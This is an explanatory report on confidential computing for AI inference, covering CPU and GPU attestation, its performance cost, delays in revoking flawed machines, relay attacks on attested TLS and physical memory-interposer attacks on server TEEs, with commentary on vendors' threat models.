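Encrypting the weights does little to keep a cloud company out if that company also controls the keys, which matters for the dispute about Anthropic's compute providers. An outsider would need to know who runs the key server, and an attestation of the inference machine doesn't reveal that.

The developer also has to keep the rules up to date. If it retires an enclave because of a security flaw but doesn't revoke the enclave's permissions, an attacker may be able to use the flawed version to access the weights.

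### Adding the GPUs

The CPU's measurement does not cover the firmware of the graphics processors (GPUs), so each GPU produces its own report.

According to Schambach and colleagues, software in the confidential virtual machine sends a random number to the NVIDIA GPU. The GPU returns measurements of its state, signed with an attestation key. It creates this key at start-up and certifies it with an identity key built into the chip. The software checks the certificates and queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any have been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the installed driver and firmware and compares them with the GPU's measurements.

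If a GPU's attestation report matches the reference values and its certificates are valid and unrevoked, the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip in confidential mode with approved firmware. The report doesn't identify the AI model running on the GPU. NVIDIA supplies the certificates, the revocation service and the reference values, so anyone relying on this check has to trust NVIDIA.

A remote user needs evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. The virtual machine can check the GPU before accepting any data and add the result to its own attestation. Gloria Z describes such a design at Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference. The CPU's measurement includes the program that checks the GPUs, so a user who trusts that program can also trust its result.

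The CPU and GPU also agree on a shared key and encrypt the data that passes between them, so the host cannot read it. A model too big for one GPU needs the same encryption on the links between GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these links out of their 2025 design, but NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt them in hardware. If a model is spread over several servers, the network between them needs protection too.

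### The cost in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the most careful recent measurements. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. They ran the same workloads on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with and without confidential computing, and changed nothing else.

| Workload | Speed lost to protection |
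|---|---|
| Inference, well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Inference, standard software without the relevant patches | About 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | About 10–13% |

The GPUs did their arithmetic at almost full speed, and nearly all the slowdown came from communication. Each command from the CPU to the GPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, so software that sends many small commands for every token slows down more than software that bundles them. Encryption between GPUs reduced their bandwidth by roughly 10–18%. With a 229-billion-parameter model on all eight GPUs, the performance loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens but only about 1% for answers of 2,048.

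Schambach and colleagues measured much worse performance on the older H200 GPU. An 8-billion-parameter model lost between 35% and 63% of its throughput, with the smallest loss when the server handled many requests at once. They call the overhead of their own system negligible, but they are comparing it with an ordinary confidential virtual machine, not an unprotected one. The older chip may not be the main reason for the losses, since Asad and Grunseid measured a 34–39% loss on a Blackwell GPU with a model of the same size and unpatched software.

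They did not time attestation or start-up, and they did not test whether the protection works. But for an operator who can tune the software, speed no longer looks like a good reason to avoid confidential inference.

### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose a lawyer wants a chat service to summarise a confidential contract, and the service's operator promises that it can't read prompts. The steps below roughly follow the design in Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, which describes an encrypted service the AI company sells to businesses.

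| Step | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| 1. The company builds the server software and publishes its expected measurement | An expert, if the source code is public and the build is reproducible. Otherwise only the company |
| 2. The server starts, and the CPU measures the software | Only the chip maker can fully check the CPU's design, though experts can look for flaws |
| 3. The CPU signs the measurement | The user's app checks the signature. Only the chip maker knows how well it guards its own keys |
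| 4. The GPU signs its own report and sets up an encrypted link to the CPU | The server's software or the user's app checks the report, and an expert can confirm that it does. Only NVIDIA can fully check the chip |
| 5. The app checks the evidence and compares the measurement | The user, through the app. An expert can check that the app really does this |
| 6. The app encrypts the contract for the enclave and sends it | An expert who examines the app |
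| 7. The enclave decrypts the contract, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer | An expert who can read the server's source code. No outsider can watch it happen |
| 8. The enclave deletes the contract | An expert who can read the source code, but only for copies inside the enclave |

The lawyer's app does almost all the checking, and the company that made the promise often supplies that app. A law firm with enough money could hire someone to write or review the app, which would make the check much more meaningful.

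Cohere has the client refuse the connection if verification fails, and encrypts requests with keys made inside the TEE, so its own network equipment handles only encrypted text. To check the evidence, it uses Intel Trust Authority, which it calls independent. The service is independent of Cohere, but if the server has an Intel processor, Intel is checking evidence about its own product. In a security review of Intel TDX, Google says that customers may delegate verification to such a service but must remain responsible for deciding whether to trust a machine.

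### What a valid attestation leaves unproved

If every check passes, the lawyer has good evidence that genuine hardware started a particular program. This leaves a good deal open:

- The program may be harmful, for example by saving every prompt.
- It may have bugs. The host controls the traffic to and from the enclave, so a mistake in how the program reads incoming data could let the host take it over. Libraries such as PyTorch, which many AI programs depend on, can also have flaws.
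- Unmeasured inputs may change what it does. Examples are feature switches, environment variables and start-up options. According to Gloria Z, an audit of WhatsApp's private AI design by the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised this problem.
- The software may change after launch. A compromised kernel could replace files that the machine measured correctly at start-up.
- Other systems may keep the data, for example if the program sends text to a search tool or a logging service.
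- The weights may exist elsewhere, for example in backups or on researchers' servers.

A company can close some of these gaps by measuring its settings along with its code and removing tools that would let someone alter the system later, but finding every bug is much harder.

Schambach and colleagues point out that in a common arrangement, the administrator of Kubernetes, the software that manages a group of servers, can get full access to the inside of a confidential virtual machine. The administrator could then read the data even though the attestation was accurate. Their design measures the AI program separately, gives decryption keys only to that program and disables functions that copy its memory. Users of a confidential service therefore need to know what administrators can do inside the virtual machine as well as outside it.

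An attestation also covers only one virtual machine on a computer. Gloria Z notes that the host can start a second one with a different model or without the required monitoring. This matters a lot to an inspector who wants to know everything a data centre is doing, but little to the lawyer, whose app encrypts the contract for the first machine.

### Why trust ends at the chip maker

Every certificate in the chain depends on the one above it, and the chain has to stop somewhere. It stops at a key that the chip maker controls. Gloria Z explains that whoever can certify attestation keys could, in principle, sign a valid report for any software without owning the chip. To the lawyer's app, that report would look the same as a real one. (An attacker who extracts an attestation key from a genuine chip can also forge reports.)

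The lawyer therefore has to trust the chipmakers, Intel or AMD for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU, to keep their keys safe, refuse to help the operator, and build chips that work as described. Outsiders can test a finished chip for flaws but can't confirm that it has no hidden function.

If an auditor inspects the factory, outsiders have to place some of their trust in the auditor instead of the manufacturer. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, already used in some commercial products, would let more people examine the security parts, but manufacturing remains hard to inspect. Requiring signatures from several independent parties would also make forgery harder.

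How much this matters depends on the user. A lawyer worried about a chat company's staff probably has little reason to fear that Intel will conspire with them, but a government that suspects a rival state of pressuring its own chip makers has much more reason to worry. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for an international AI treaty to rely only on hardware vendors based in one country.

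### How flawed machines can keep a trusted status

When researchers find a flaw in a processor, the chip maker usually releases a fix. It also has to decide when its attestation data should stop listing machines without the fix as approved. Intel calls this process trusted computing base recovery.

*SoK*, a 2022 paper by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, examined how well remote attestation worked for SGX, Intel's earlier TEE for single programs. One case was Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep transactions private. According to the project's website, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, two flaws became public on 9 August 2022, but affected computers could still pass attestation and join the network. Using an affected computer that they fully controlled, the researchers obtained a master key that could decrypt all of the network's private transactions, including past ones.

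Secret Network stopped accepting new machines on 4 October, soon after the researchers contacted it. Intel had planned to change the attestation status in March 2023, seven months after disclosure, but moved the change up to 29 November 2022 for some products and to January for popular servers and desktops. Neither step could make earlier transactions secret again if someone else had already taken the key, just as such steps could not make stolen weights secret again.

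Intel justifies such delays by saying that an immediate change could cut off a large share of a service's users, whose machines would not yet have received the update. The delay also gives computer makers time to release fixes, which took them almost two months for the major SGX flaws that the researchers surveyed.

Services can also accept computers that attestation reports as out of date. PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs, did so. The researchers extracted attestation keys from one such computer and used them to obtain disc keys that the enclave should have protected. SGX.Fail predicted that PowerDVD would keep accepting outdated computers, because few customers would update their firmware to watch a film.

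Intel now lets the verifier choose how soon it gets the new requirements that follow a flaw. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, a verifier that asks for "early" data gets them when the flaw becomes public. One that asks for "standard" data, or doesn't specify, gets them 12 months later. Scott_R_Intel's customer notice, *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, confirms that "standard" is the default and explains how to request intermediate versions.

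Intel disclosed a set of TDX flaws on 10 February 2026, but the default data will not require the fixes until 10 February 2027. In December 2026, a verifier that uses the default can therefore still treat a machine without those fixes as up to date. This one-year delay is longer than the seven months Intel first planned in 2022, though a careful verifier no longer has to accept it.

Intel also lets the verifying party set its own policy on which statuses to accept and for how long, so two services can receive the same evidence from the same machine and reach different decisions. Users can't tell which policy applies unless the service publishes it or their own software verifies the evidence.

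Once a processor passes its end-of-servicing date, Intel stops assessing it for flaws. After the next recovery event, the processor no longer gets a positive attestation result, at least from verifiers that use sufficiently recent data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and attested properties

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a user check which model answered without trusting the chip maker. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The server then proves mathematically that a given answer came from those weights and a given prompt. The server still has to read the prompt to do this, so the proof does not keep the operator from reading it.

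High overhead has been the main obstacle. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured the overhead of zkLLM, an earlier proof system, at 249 to 341 times ordinary inference for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports much lower overhead. Its system takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it proves, and proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. On one GPU, it proved a request of that length to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds.

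However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable is therefore mainly useful for models whose weights are already public. Its proofs also apply to a modified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In one test, the modified and original versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, so a company would have to serve customers the modified model for the proofs to cover the outputs they receive.

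Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it works on a 401-billion-parameter model and processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, but by default each proof checks only one token of the answer. Proof systems like this are becoming practical for spot checks, but proving every answer would still take many times more computation than producing it.

Another approach still uses a TEE but attests to something more useful than the software's identity. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that can attest how someone trained, tested or used a model. For example, a developer could run a safety test inside a TEE and give a regulator signed evidence that a model with a particular hash received a particular score, without showing the regulator the weights or a confidential dataset.

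Training data are often too large for protected memory, and training software usually reads them in random order. Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this by hashing each record as the software reads it, using a hash that gives the same result in any order. On an Intel CPU with TDX and an NVIDIA H100, the overhead for common operations was less than 11%. The evidence still depends on trust in Intel and NVIDIA. The threat model excludes physical attacks and leaves side channels, which leak information through timing or memory traffic, to other defences.

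*PAL*M* makes a regulator's question easier to answer, but a high score inside a TEE doesn't show that the test was good or that the developer serves the same model to customers. The developer can address the second problem by also attesting the deployed model, so that its hash can be compared with the tested model's.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) applies a similar idea to secret software. A TEE runs the audit and signs a certificate with the verdict, and users can check the certificate without seeing the code. If the chip maker finds a flaw and revokes the platform version that produced the certificate, the certificate becomes invalid and the company has to rerun the audit on an updated machine.

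## Whether the attested machine is the one receiving the data

A valid attestation protects the lawyer's contract only if the app is connected to the processor that produced the attestation. Otherwise the lawyer may send the contract to a machine that nobody has checked.

### How a relay works

In a relay attack, an attacker's server sits between the app and a real enclave. When the app sends a random number and asks for an attestation, the attacker forwards the request to the enclave and passes the enclave's genuine report back to the app. The signature, the random number and the measurement are all correct, but the app then encrypts the contract for the attacker's server.

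The defence is channel binding, which means putting something in the signed report that belongs only to this encrypted connection. *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) defines its purpose as ensuring that the party on the connection is the one that underwent attestation. Engineers have known about the problem for years. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned of relay attacks and put the binding information in the server's certificate. Eric Rescorla, who edited the current version of the TLS standard, wrote of attestation in a meeting chat that "if it's not bound to the channel, it's useless", according to the IETF (2025) log. (The IETF is the body that sets internet standards.)

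The hard part is choosing what to put in the report. Most of these services use TLS, the protocol that also protects ordinary websites. A TLS 1.3 connection starts with a handshake:

1. The app sends a random number and a temporary public value.
2. The server replies with its own temporary public value. Both sides can now compute a shared secret, from which they derive keys for the rest of the handshake.
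3. The server sends a certificate containing a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key by signing the conversation so far.
4. Both sides derive the application keys, which encrypt the prompt and the answer.

Many confidential services use intra-handshake attestation, meaning they send the attestation during the handshake, often inside the certificate. The enclave therefore signs its report before the application keys exist.

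### Seven bindings that failed

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a formal analysis of whether this can work, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026). It models TLS 1.3 in ProVerif, a tool that checks whether an attacker can break a protocol's security rules. The attacker in the model can intercept and forward messages, and may also have obtained the private key for the server's certificate.

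The rule they tested was roughly this, where $ev$ is the attestation evidence and $x$ and $y$ are connection secrets:

$Client(ev, x) \land Server(ev, y) \Rightarrow x = y$

If a client accepts evidence that an enclave produced, the evidence must have been produced and accepted on the same connection. A relay breaks this rule because the client shares one secret with the attacker while the enclave has a different one.

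The researchers checked the rule for three secrets of increasing value: the shared secret, the handshake key and the application key. The table shows their results, as given in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026), and the products they matched to each binding.

| What the evidence contains | Strongest secret it is tied to | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS random number | None | Meta, according to the July and August lists |
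| A separate random number for attestation | None | No product named |
| An "early exporter", a value derived from the client's opening message | Shared secret | No product named |
| The server's public key | None | No product named |
| Attestation number and early exporter | Shared secret | No product named |
| Attestation number and public key | None | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium test project; Meta, according to the September list |
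| Attestation number, public key and early exporter | Shared secret | An early IETF draft |
| The researchers' own proposal | Handshake key | None |

None of the seven existing ways of binding attestation evidence to a connection prevented relaying. The researchers' own proposal ties the evidence only to the handshake key, which protects the remaining setup messages but not the prompt. They concluded that tying the evidence to the application key may be impossible within the handshake without further assumptions.

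If the evidence contains only the client's random number, an attacker can pose as the enclave by forwarding messages. If it also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key to sign the handshake. Someone who steals that key can pose as the enclave but can't use it to decrypt recorded traffic, because TLS encrypts the data with other keys.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) covers only new connections in which the server alone proves its identity. It describes a weakness in protocol designs, not a break-in at a live service. The researchers write that they took no data from any real system and withheld their exploit code. They also report that other IETF participants reproduced the results, some with their own models and demonstrations.

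### What CVE-2026-33697 covers

CVE-2026-33697, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, was published on 26 March 2026. It describes a flaw in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. The record, as reproduced by OpenCVE (2026), lists the severity as high, at 7.5 out of 10. The developers had redesigned the affected part of the software in version 0.7.0 without removing the flaw, and no patch existed when the record was published.

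The attack is difficult. According to the record, the attacker must first extract the temporary private key that the enclave uses in the handshake, through physical access, a side channel or a transient-execution attack (which exploits the way processors run instructions ahead of time). OpenCVE put the probability of exploitation below 1%.

Press reports made the CVE number seem to cover more than it does. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) linked it to Meta's Private Processing and to Contrast without mentioning Cocos AI. The researchers contributed to this, because Sardar's August draft lists Meta under the same number and cites Meta's white paper. The listing reflects their judgement that Meta's published design has the same weakness. Edgeless Systems published a separate advisory for Contrast, with a severity of 7.4, and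 another company, Privasys, acknowledged that the Cocos AI flaw also affected two of its products.

The September draft cites later findings with scores of up to 10, but not all of them are relay attacks. The highest-rated published advisory, for Contrast, concerns security policies that fail to detect some substituted software images. The draft's count of 14 published entries also includes the original Cocos AI flaw three times, because three databases list it.

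Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for several attacks on processors, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker may first need one of those processor attacks to get the private key, and two of the physical attacks in the comparison have no score.

### What Meta's design does

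Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, in confidential virtual machines. After an outside audit, Meta began including a random value from each connection in its attestations. In July, Sardar and colleagues listed this value as the only thing binding Meta's attestation to the connection. In September, they listed an "updated spec" that also includes the server's public key.

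Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated 20 October 2026) describes software inside the virtual machine that creates a new key pair for every connection request. The AMD processor then signs a report containing a hash of the public key and a hash of a bundle that includes the client's random number. According to Meta, the key's presence in the report shows that only the virtual machine can use communications protected by that key.

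That reasoning holds as long as the private key stays inside the virtual machine, but the formal analysis covers the case where the key leaks. The white paper's account of attestation and connections doesn't mention the CVE or directly address a leaked key. The design does limit the damage, because each request gets a new key and a report containing that request's random number. A key stolen from an earlier connection should therefore be useless in a later one, and an attacker would have to steal the right key while the app was connecting.

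In September, Sardar and colleagues still described Meta and Contrast as vulnerable. This seems a fair description of Meta's protocol, but it doesn't show that anyone can read WhatsApp users' messages.

### The reply from Anjuna

Steve Van Lare is vice president of engineering at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) replied that the researchers had broken one way of connecting attestation to TLS, not the hardware or attestation itself. He is correct, because their analysis assumes that the processor works and that its attestation is genuine. Replacing the protocol could therefore fix the problem without replacing the chips.

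Van Lare recommends checking each enclave before a session starts, giving a secret only to enclaves that pass, and using that secret to set up the private connection. Anjuna sells this design. It would stop an impostor that never received the secret, but Van Lare goes too far in saying that it makes diversion impossible, because someone still has to deliver the secret to the right enclave. That is the same binding problem at an earlier stage. An attacker who can extract a TLS key from an enclave might also be able to extract the new secret, and a secret that lasts for many connections would be more valuable to steal than one of Meta's single-use keys.

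The reply is also of limited comfort to a user whose app relies on an affected protocol, because even if the processor is sound, the app can't be sure that it is talking to that processor.

### Where the IETF stands

The IETF set up the SEAT working group on 9 October 2025, according to the Internet Society's *New Working Groups*. The group's charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard that ties attestation to a TLS 1.3 connection without changing TLS. The group plans to have researchers formally analyse the protocol while it writes the specification.

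By late September 2026, the group had adopted only a document on security goals and use cases, according to the IETF document list. Two competing protocol proposals were still the work of individual participants. One performs attestation during the handshake and adds a way to repeat it later, while the other, called Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators, performs it after the handshake has finished.

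Waiting until the connection is set up lets the enclave include in its report a value derived from the connection's secrets. In a relay, the app's connection to the attacker and the attacker's connection to the enclave have different secrets, so the value in the enclave's report would not match the one derived from the app's connection. The app must wait for this extra check before sending private data. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends binding attestations to the full record of the handshake and cites this proposal as an example.

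Sardar believes that attestation after the handshake can achieve the strongest binding, and argues that combining it with earlier attestation adds complexity without extra security. Sardar isn't neutral, having helped present the post-handshake proposal in March, when its supporters asked the group to consider adopting it (IETF, 2026, slides). But some developers have acted on the findings. An earlier handshake-based draft was withdrawn in July, the Confidential Computing Consortium's test project closed, and Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake in September.

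There may be other ways to do it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which puts a hash of the server's temporary public value in the attestation. With $Y = g^y$ as that value, the evidence contains:

$b = H(Encode(role, group, Y))$

The app computes the same hash from the value it received and rejects evidence made for any other value. Sardar and colleagues tested seven bindings, but not this one. It depends on the virtual machine's kernel and TLS software keeping $y$ secret, and it conflicts with their general argument that the evidence must incorporate a secret shared by both sides. An independent formal analysis would help settle whether it works.

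### Which building, and whose?

A perfect binding would prove that the connection ends in a genuine enclave running the expected program. But anyone with a suitable processor may be able to start the same program, so the enclave could be in an unexpected building. Location matters because chip makers exclude many physical attacks from their security promises.

The blog post *Move fast, make shit* describes how a cloud provider could exploit this. The provider decides which machine handles each job, so it needs only one machine with stolen chip secrets to target a chosen customer. Meta tries to prevent this targeting by routing requests through an outside company that hides the user's internet address, and by choosing the machine without knowing who the user is. This protects a particular person only if the outside company doesn't cooperate with Meta, and it doesn't protect users who are sent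 to the compromised machine by chance.

A service can also restrict which processors its users accept. AMD signs attestations with a key specific to each chip, so an app with a list of approved chips can tell them from others. In the September draft, Sardar and colleagues note that the IETF discussions left open how a client learns which chip identities are legitimate.

Meta publishes the identities of its authorised machines in a log run by Cloudflare, which should keep out a stranger's processor, even a genuine one. Researchers can inspect the entries, but they have to trust Meta to list only machines that it has properly secured. They also have to trust Cloudflare to keep the log honestly, since Meta describes it as a simple log without the cryptographic structure that many transparency logs use. An entry shows that Meta vouches for a chip, but not where the chip is or whether someone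 has moved it since Meta listed it.

Ordinary certificates are another way to link a machine to its owner. The Cocos AI record suggests using certificates signed by a certificate authority, together with attestation in both directions, to reduce the risk of relaying. The client then has to trust the authority to check who receives a certificate, and the organisation to protect its private key. This helps against outsiders, but not against a dishonest operator, who already holds a valid certificate.

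Timing a chip's reply can give some evidence of where it is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a new challenge within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometres away. Processing and network delays make the possible area larger, so timing might help establish the country but not the building. The verifier has to know where the computer sending the challenge is, and trust that nobody has copied the chip's key to a closer machine. A fast reply also doesn't show who owns the chip.

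## What physical access to a server can defeat

A chip's location matters because someone with physical access to a server can attack it in ways that an intruder on the network can't. A server's memory is on modules separate from the processor, and data travels between them over exposed wires. TEEs encrypt that data, but four studies published in 2025 and 2026 found that the encryption in current server processors doesn't stop an attacker who attaches a small device to the wires.

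### What server processors gave up for speed

The processor encrypts each block of data with a secret key before sending it to memory. The server TEEs made by Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, in which the same input always gives the same output. If $K$ is the key, $a$ is the block's physical address and $m$ is the data, the memory holds:

$C = E_K(a, m)$

Including the address in the encryption makes the same data look different in two places. But at any one address, identical data produces identical ciphertext (encrypted data) until the key changes, as Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor*. An observer can't read the data directly but can see when an earlier value returns. If only a few values are possible, that may be enough to identify the value.

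The other weakness is a lack of freshness, meaning the processor can't check whether the encrypted data it reads back is the newest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone prevents a new line from being written, the old one remains and still makes sense.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers protected against both problems by varying the encryption on every write and detecting old data. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up these protections on servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

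The protections add a lot of overhead at that scale because the processor needs a tamper-proof record of the latest version of every block. If each 64-byte block needed an eight-byte counter, a terabyte of memory would need about 125 gigabytes of counters, and the processor would have to keep checking them. Large AI models need a lot of memory and move data through it constantly, so the overhead would affect them more than most programs.

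### Four studies in about a year

Two research groups did most of this work. A group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, which observe memory traffic without changing it. A group led from KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM and DDRop, which interfere with the traffic. All four attacks use an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module.

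According to the WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), their attack mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity, the assurance that nobody has altered the data.

The table draws on the researchers' publications, the chip makers' notices, SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and The Hacker News's report on Battering RAM (2025). DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

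| | WireTap (2025) | Battering RAM (2025) | TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDRop (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Georgia Tech, Purdue | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC | KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University, Google |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| TEEs affected | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
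| Access assumed | Physical access to the server | Physical access to the motherboard, and privileged access to the host's software | Physical access, and control of the host's operating system | One brief visit, and control of the host's software |
| Reported equipment cost | Under $1,000 | $50 | Under $1,000 | $159 |
| Main result | Extracted an SGX attestation key | Corrupted encrypted memory or replaced it with old data | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine | Made processors accept old data. On TDX, read a victim's memory and forged a measurement |
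| Vendor response | Intel: out of scope | Intel: out of scope. AMD: out of scope, no fix planned | Intel: out of scope. AMD: out of scope, no fix planned | Intel and AMD coordinated the disclosure with the researchers |

This evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations, not from investigations of real thefts. The demonstrations weaken a common argument in defence of TEEs, that physical attacks need a specialised laboratory. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of equipment for observing memory traffic at around $170,000, and that companies using TEEs had cited such costs as a reason not to worry. Their equipment cost less than $1,000 and was within reach of hobbyists. The $159 figure for DDRop covers only parts, not assembly or the research needed to design the device.

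The attacks have also become easier to hide. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop's device is small, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. After that, the attacker works entirely through software and doesn't need to return to the building.

### Passing the check without the protection

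TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. Someone with such a key can sign a report for any software on any processor, and the report will pass verification against Intel's certificates. Intel's process for retiring machines with known flaws doesn't help, because there is no update for a verifier to require. Intel could revoke a stolen key, but only after someone noticed and reported the theft.

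The result also undermines NVIDIA's GPU attestation, although the researchers did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip. They took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as coming from their own machine. Users normally rely on the CPU's report to confirm that the enclave checked its own GPU. If that report is forged, the GPU's report can be valid and still describe hardware that the user's data never reaches.

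Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications built with Dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running programs in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a front end for a large language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

Suppose the lawyer from the earlier example connects to such a machine. The app receives valid Intel and NVIDIA signatures and the expected measurement, so it sends the contract. The machine's owner can then read the contract like any other file.

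The attacker may not need access to a cloud company's building. Sakurai considers someone who attacks their own server and then passes it off as one in a guarded data centre. The attacker would still have to get the lawyer's app to connect to that server, but the guards at the real data centre could not prevent this.

Better protection for attestation keys would not solve the whole problem. Chuang and colleagues also obtained the master key of the blockchain Secret Network by extracting a secret directly from the network's own enclave, without using a stolen attestation key. Other research had exposed the network's master key in 2022 through different flaws. AMD's newest server processors have a feature that hides a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it was meant to stop software attacks and doesn't hide the same data from a device on the memory wires.

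DDRop also leads to a false attestation, but without a stolen key. The attacker starts a confidential virtual machine containing code of their choice, then replaces its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. A genuine Intel processor then signs the false measurement.

A remote customer has no obvious way to detect this. Even if the company has published its source code, made the build reproducible and recorded the right measurement in a transparency log, a false report can contain that measurement while the server runs a different program. The customer's app would compare the reported and published measurements and find that they match. A false report could also lead a developer's key server to send the decryption key for the weights to a machine that does not protect them.

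In TDX's default mode, the researchers could also read the memory of another virtual machine, as a dishonest host might do to a customer. They restored the altered data afterwards, and the victim's attestation status did not change. An optional TDX mode adds cryptographic integrity checks. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that this mode stops tampering between virtual machines that use different keys, but doesn't stop attackers from forging their own virtual machine's measurement.

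### What the companies exclude in writing

Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice published when the attack became public, that the research did not change Intel's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position on Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It planned no mitigations for either attack because its published threat model for SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks.

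A company may still mitigate an attack that it has declared out of scope, but customers have no promise of a fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and could let an attacker run code on the processor's security component. AMD called this attack out of scope too, but released mitigations in December 2025 as an additional layer of defence.

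Chip makers put much of the responsibility for side channels on software developers. In April 2026, Intel responded to research on what a malicious host could infer from a confidential virtual machine, stating that software inside the TEE can mitigate the attack by following Intel's guidance (*TDXRay*, 2026). In May, AMD said the research revealed no new vulnerabilities in its products and recommended that developers avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets (*TDXRay*, 2026). A customer therefore also has to know whether the AI service's developer followed this advice, which the chip's attestation doesn't establish by itself.

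NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that people with privileged access to the infrastructure, including data-centre and support staff, should not be able to see model weights, keys or decrypted memory "through normal platform control". The next paragraph excludes side channels and physical attack. NVIDIA therefore intends to stop a technician who uses the usual administrative tools, but does not promise to stop one who attaches a device to the server.

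Cohere's *Security Model* promises that its encrypted service protects prompts and responses "even from the operator of the underlying infrastructure". It says that customers don't need to trust the cloud provider and that the design should defend against a privileged insider there. But it also lists side channels and attacks requiring "deep physical access" as remaining risks.

Cohere's examples of deep physical access are measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions and probing the inside of the chip. These are harder than the four attacks in the table, which target the connection to memory and leave the processor intact. Nothing in Cohere's design suggests that it withstands those easier attacks, because it relies on the same Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware that they target. A careful reader could still conclude that it does, since Cohere's threat model includes an insider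 and its examples of residual risk are all harder attacks.

Cohere deserves some credit for putting its threat model where customers can find it. Advertising is usually less careful. In its annual platform security report, Intel (2026) promotes its technology as giving "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads". Someone who reads only that phrase would not expect the protection to exclude attacks that use a $159 device.

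The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, treats monitoring the wires between chips as in scope, and WireTap and TEE.fail appear to do this. Both attacks therefore arguably fall within the group's definition but outside the threat models of the best-known products.

### Whether a guarded data centre is enough

The chip makers' position makes more sense given where they expect these processors to run. Chuang and colleagues describe server TEEs as designed for data centres, where the operator is responsible for physical security. An attacker has to reach a server to attach anything to it, and Sakurai agrees that tightly guarded sites resist these attacks better. Most attackers a cloud customer worries about, such as criminals on the internet and other customers on the same machine, never enter the server room.

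De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. They list several ways that an attacker could get the brief access DDRop needs:

- A technician, system administrator or contractor could install the device.
- Someone could add it, or swap in a modified memory module, before the server reaches the data centre.
- Police or a government could compel the operator to give them access.

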